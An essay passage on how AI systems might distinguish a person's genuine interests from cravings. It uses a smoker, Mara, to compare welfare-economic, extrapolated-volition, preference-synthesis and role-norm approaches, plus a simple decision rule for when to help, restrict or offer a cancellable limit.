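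If we keep all eight choices, gum ranks above nothing, because she never chooses nothing when she could have gum. Cigarettes can't be ranked against gum or nothing, because her choices conflict. A system that followed this ranking would make sure she had gum, but would have no basis for encouraging or discouraging her smoking.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that a ranking of this kind is never circular, and that no other ranking draws more distinctions without overruling some choice. But a single contrary choice can leave two options unranked. If Mara plays the piano instead of watching television on a thousand evenings and does the reverse once, neither is unambiguously better.

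We can get a fuller ranking by discarding choices made under bad conditions. If we discard the midnight column, gum ranks first, taking nothing second and a cigarette last. The midnight cigarette then counts as a mistake, which Bernheim and Rangel define as a choice made under suspect conditions and contradicted by choices made under other conditions. If we discard the morning column instead, a cigarette ranks first, gum second and taking nothing last. Gum ranks above taking nothing in both cases, because removing choices can't overturn an unambiguous ranking.

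Everything else depends on which column of Mara's choices we discard, the morning one or the midnight one. Some people would say that she sees her situation clearly in the morning because the cigarette is far off. Others would say that she appreciates a cigarette properly only when she is about to smoke it, and that in the morning she over-intellectualises. Bernheim and Rangel say that her choices can't settle this. They also reject asking her which of her choices should count. She would have to answer before midnight, so her answer would be another choice made at a distance, and we would need a reason to trust it over the choice at midnight. Asking her which kind of answer to trust would raise the same question.

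Going by what Mara does most often wouldn't work either. A person may think best in conditions that rarely occur, so her five evenings without a cigarette could be better evidence of her genuine interests than the ninety-five when she smoked.

Bernheim and Rangel instead look for evidence that the person misperceived his options. Someone might choose one option when all the alternatives are described aloud, and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the first choice. They think the cues in their model of addiction have a similar effect, so a helper should rely on choices made without those cues, such as commitments made in advance.

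Some addicts, however, may perceive their options accurately. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, a former cocaine user can expect little pleasure from the drug and still feel a strong urge to take it. He hasn't misjudged what it would be like, so a test for misperception might not exclude his choice. In a footnote, Bernheim and Rangel say that impairments which prevent people from doing what they want are relevant too. This covers him, but to say that an impairment stopped him from doing what he wanted, we need to know what he wanted. That weakens the framework's main attraction, which was that it would make such knowledge unnecessary.

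If nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as in severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel would substitute the choices of similar people whose decision-making is intact. This method might also apply to a heavy smoker who encounters smoking cues all day. But the choices of former smokers would suggest that she wants to quit, whereas those of people who smoke occasionally and enjoy it would suggest that she wants to cut down, so the answer could depend on whose choices are used.

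### Asking what a wiser Mara would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI meant to act for all of humanity. Roughly, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and people's wishes about how to extrapolate would guide the process. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B.

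Some of the extrapolation is that easy for Mara, such as correcting a false belief about how long withdrawal lasts, but the rest is harder. If she wishes she were a non-smoker, extrapolating toward the person she wishes she were would count against cigarettes. But if she learned that the wish came from her parents' disapproval, she might lose it. If reasonable ways of extrapolating gave different answers, a system that followed Yudkowsky's principle would not interfere with her smoking.

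To extrapolate Mara's wishes, though, a system already has to distinguish them from the obstacles to them. A simulated Mara who thought faster but kept her craving might find cleverer ways to get cigarettes. Yudkowsky's answer would be to follow her own wishes about the extrapolation, for instance that it should leave the craving out. That helps if she has such wishes and the system can identify them, but it makes the result depend on second-order desires, which may come from shame or manipulation.

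Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that people's values can't be inferred from their behaviour without normative assumptions. In 2019, Armstrong proposed making those assumptions explicit and building on them. His research agenda, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*, starts from what he calls partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their heads, such as imagining a situation with one thing changed and finding it better or worse.

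1. Identify the person's partial preferences and give each one a weight.
2. Use her preferences about her preferences to adjust the weights.
3. Combine the results into a single utility function.

Suppose the system finds that Mara has three partial preferences about smoking. At midnight, she imagines a cigarette and finds the thought attractive (weight +6). On the stairs, she imagines being less out of breath (weight −3). When she thinks about who she wants to be, she imagines herself as a non-smoker (weight −2). The total is +1, so the system rates smoking as slightly good. If Mara also thinks her midnight urges should count half as much, the first weight falls to +3 and the total becomes −2.

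The strength of the higher-order preference matters. If she discounts her midnight urges only slightly, say by a tenth, the total is +0.4 and smoking still comes out ahead. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, say that a weak preference about preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong preference about the world. This seems right, and it is an advantage over a test that gives unendorsed desires no weight at all.

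But the procedure needs some way to set the weights. If the weight of 6 measures how strongly she craves a cigarette, the procedure counts wanting as value from the start. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a partial preference and how to compare an urge with a thought about who she wants to be. Armstrong aims for an adequate result, not a uniquely correct one, so he can reply that many reasonable choices of weights would avoid disaster. That is probably true for a smoker who is desperate to quit, but if she is ambivalent, as in the example, a small change in the weights changes the answer.

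### Whether there is a rational Mara to find

These corrections seem to assume that removing Mara's errors would leave a consistent set of preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists who "purify" preferences tacitly treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Lapses of attention, memory and self-control belong to the shell, and the economists try to discover what the agent inside would choose. Infante and colleagues know of no psychological theory that explains how this inner agent could arrive at its preferences.

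A cafeteria example illustrates the problem. An ordinary man called Joe chooses cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. A hypothetical SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control.

1. If Joe's true preference is the one he would have without errors of reasoning, it is the one that SuperReasoner has.
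2. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would taste and what it would do to his health. But these facts may not determine whether cake is better than fruit, all things considered.
3. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, since he feels the same inclination as Joe.
4. So SuperReasoner may choose differently depending on the display, and Joe may have no true preference to recover.

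Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for the following week. The workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy when asked in the late afternoon, when most would have been hungrier. The time of the decision seems a poor reason for wanting a Mars bar a week later, but the experiment doesn't show whether the afternoon choice or one made earlier in the day was the mistake.

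The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues criticise, replied that we don't need an inner agent to correct a preference. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one, we can conclude that a rational version of her would choose the fruit. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked.

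Hausman's method works for the Mara who hides her cigarettes, because her regret, her requests and her plans all support the same conclusion. It is less convincing when a person's attitudes are evenly balanced. Mara could become consistent by giving up cigarettes, but also by caring less about her health and regretting nothing, and consistency alone doesn't favour either. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result, similarly finds that existing approaches differ mainly in which of two principles they rely on. One is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context of the choice, and the other is that the person's own choices are authoritative. It is hard to keep both if her choices change with the context.

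The objection is weaker for addiction than for cake. Infante and colleagues themselves say that a model with two conflicting systems is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, or a former user who deliberately avoids cues. Their attempts to quit or avoid cues are evidence of a conflict, and there is no such evidence in Joe's case. A learner may therefore be able to find out that Mara wants not to smoke, even if there is no fact about whether she prefers Chopin to Schubert.

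Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest view of correction. Someone who models unemployment may have to give every job seeker a single home address, although some have two homes and some have none. This makes the data usable but doesn't show where people really live. A learner could likewise give Mara a tidy reward function as a working simplification. Its designers would then have less reason to let it override her, because they couldn't claim that its reward function showed what she really wanted.

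### Aiming at something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, while a general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant.

Under this proposal, the right response to Mara's smoking depends on the responder's role. A shop's ordering system might sell cigarettes to any adult who asks but stop advertising them to anyone who tells it to. A health coach should ask whether she has thought about quitting. A personal assistant that agreed in the morning to keep the pack hidden should honour the agreement at midnight, or at least remind her of it. None of them needs a complete theory of her well-being, just as pharmacists, teachers and bartenders do their jobs without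 one.

But roles often include a duty to act in someone's interest, so the question of what is in that person's interest remains. Existing norms may also be bad. Tobacco sellers, for example, followed accepted commercial standards for decades. And a company that profits from cravings would want a place in any negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that open negotiation at least exposes these conflicts, which a reward function learned from purchases would hide. Norms could rule out the worst conduct, such as advertising to people who have asked for help, even while people disagree about contented smokers.

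Infante and colleagues mention another possible target, Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion, under which it is better for people to have more options, regardless of which they prefer. This avoids having to find Mara's true preferences, but she has asked her partner to take an option away. Sugden could answer that a locked box is also an option, so a system should offer it. In their 2005 paper, Bernheim and Rangel object that an approach based only on opportunities ignores good evidence, such as the fact that no reframing would lead a typical person to choose two years in prison over two weeks at a resort in Hawaii.

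Other proposals still aim to learn what people value but represent those values in more detail. Giving each outcome a single number puts every value on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as ranges and lists of separate scores. If a cigarette scores 6 for pleasure and −10 for health, and not smoking scores 0 for both, neither option is better on every count. A system using separate scores wouldn't rank them until it had evidence of whether and how Mara weighs pleasure against health.

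They also want systems to learn the concepts people use to make decisions, since people often construct preferences from reasons. Mara might call her piano practice "absorbing" and her smoking "a nuisance" or "my only quiet moment". The last description suggests she values the quiet, which a system could help her find without tobacco.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman used a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. The model wrote down each value as a short list of things to attend to, and participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well.

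The trial concerned how a chatbot should answer divisive questions, so it doesn't show that the method can identify cravings. Attention is also an awkward basis for identifying them, because cravings capture attention. Asking whether people would be wiser for attending to something might help. Mara could say that she attends closely to the lighter in her pocket without thinking anyone would be wiser for doing so. But articulate people could still make a craving sound like a considered value.

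### Acting while unsure

A system could also maintain several hypotheses about what Mara wants and choose an action that is reasonable under all of them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows that a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision gives it information about her preferences. That reason weakens if she makes mistakes. With cravings, how useful her decision is depends on when the system defers to her. If Mara would demand the pack at midnight whether or not she had a craving, her demand would give the system no information about whether she had one.

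Suppose that the system can do one of three things about an activity.

- Help, for instance by keeping Mara supplied. This is worth 1 if the activity is an interest and −3 if it is a craving.
- Restrict, by keeping the thing from her whatever she says. This is worth −4 if it is an interest and 2 if it is a craving.
- Offer a limit that she may refuse, such as a locked box. This is worth 0 either way.

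If p is the probability that the activity is a craving, the expected values are

help = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−3) = 1 − 4p

restrict = (1 − p) × (−4) + p × 2 = 6p − 4

limit = 0

Helping is best when p is below 0.25, and restricting is best when p is above about 0.67. Between those values, the system should offer the limit. If it has good evidence that smoking is a craving and puts p at 0.6, it should still only offer the box. If it puts p at 0.05 for the piano, it should buy her sheet music.

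The limit makes a large difference when p is near 0.5. If the system could only help or restrict, it would switch from one to the other at p = 0.5, where both have an expected value of −1.

The payoffs are invented, and the thresholds move with them.

| Change to the payoffs | Help if p is below | Restrict if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| The craving is for a deadly drug: helping with it is worth −9 and restricting it 8 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
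| The interest is central to her life: restricting it is worth −10 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Offering a limit insults her, and is worth −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| If it is a craving, she accepts the limit half the time, which is then worth 2. If it is an interest, she refuses | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the fourth case, the system never does better by offering the limit. In the fifth, the limit becomes more attractive because it sorts people. If Mara accepted it whenever she had a craving and refused it whenever she didn't, the system would never have a reason to restrict her against her will.

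Questions can be valuable for the same reason. Suppose p is 0.4, so the system would offer the limit, which has an expected value of 0. It could first ask Mara whether she wishes she didn't smoke. Assume she says yes 80 per cent of the time if she has a craving and 30 per cent of the time if she doesn't. After a yes, p rises to 0.64 and the system still offers the limit. After a no, p falls to 0.16 and helping is worth 0.36. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 0.18 on average, and the system should ask if the question would annoy her by less than that.

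These calculations leave out the hardest step, which is estimating p. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means the system can't infer it from behaviour alone, and the 80 and 30 per cent are assumptions about how honestly Mara answers. The probability also combines doubt about whether Mara enjoys smoking, which the system could investigate, with doubt about whether enjoyment is what matters, which it couldn't settle by watching her. The rule is still useful because designers who use it have to state their assumptions and can see which ones change the decision.

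There are also too few categories. If Mara smokes to stop withdrawal, the system needs a fourth action, such as offering a nicotine patch. If she smokes partly for pleasure and partly from craving, a limit of six cigarettes a day may suit her better than unlimited smoking or none.

### Two ways to fail her

A system can harm Mara by feeding a craving or by restricting an interest, and either mistake can look like success. If it feeds a craving, she keeps ordering and seems satisfied. If it restricts an interest, she stops, and the system can discount her complaints as signs of addiction. Complaints don't distinguish an interest from a craving, because a pianist kept from her piano would complain as loudly as a smoker kept from cigarettes.

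The second kind of mistake has a long history. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. In their 2005 paper, Bernheim and Rangel warn that if we may call drug use contrary to someone's true interests, people will say the same about choices in literature, religion or sexual orientation. Less serious versions of this mistake would be easy to build into software, since serious musicians also show many of the outward signs of addiction. The more unusual a person's taste, the fewer similar people the system would have for comparison.

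Calling a choice a mistake can also hide the fact that a helper is overruling someone's preference. Infante and colleagues compare a policy that "corrects" adults' errors with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it, so there is no error to correct, and the parent overrules the child openly. If Mara loves smoking and knows the risks, a system that hides her cigarettes is also overruling her, and its designers should admit that.

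Defenders of tobacco control often say that it only helps people achieve what they already want, a position called means paternalism. This defense applies to the Mara who is trying to quit, but not to the contented smoker. Kniess, in *Shaping people's preferences*, argues that governments may sometimes go further and shape what people want. An elected government can at least defend such a policy in public and be voted out over it. A private assistant that quietly changed its users' desires would not be accountable in this way.

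Overriding people needs a stricter standard than a small expected gain. Suppose a system following the decision rule restricts 100 people, each with a 0.7 probability of having a craving. About 70 gain 2 each and about 30 lose 4 each, for a net gain of 20. But the 30 have lost something good through no fault of their own, and the benefit to the others doesn't compensate them. Someone who wanted to be 90 per cent sure before restricting anyone would have to value restricting an interest at −18, a harm nine times as large as the benefit of restricting a craving.

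Views on correcting learned preferences differ on who bears the burden of proof. Bernheim and Rangel place it on anyone who wants to disregard a choice, and they set a high scientific threshold that evidence from choices alone can't meet. Infante and colleagues would place it on anyone who claims to know a preference that a person's choices don't show. Under an objective list theory, a system might need to justify both supplying something as harmful as cigarettes and keeping anyone from music. Under norms for roles, the burden depends on the job, so a pharmacist must have grounds for dispensing a dangerous drug, while a grocer needs none for selling chocolate.

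On views that give authority to what people endorse, Mara's request for help shifts the burden of proof. Until she asks, a system needs evidence that she has a craving she would reject before it restricts her, but after that it needs evidence that she has changed her mind before it brings her the pack at midnight. It seems reasonable to hold a company that earns money from every cigarette to a higher standard before it treats her orders as evidence of what is good for her.

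One practical option is a limit that Mara can cancel with a day's notice. If she cancels at midnight because of a craving, she can withdraw the cancellation in the morning. If she has really decided that she likes smoking and wants to be left alone, the limit lasts only a day longer than she wants.
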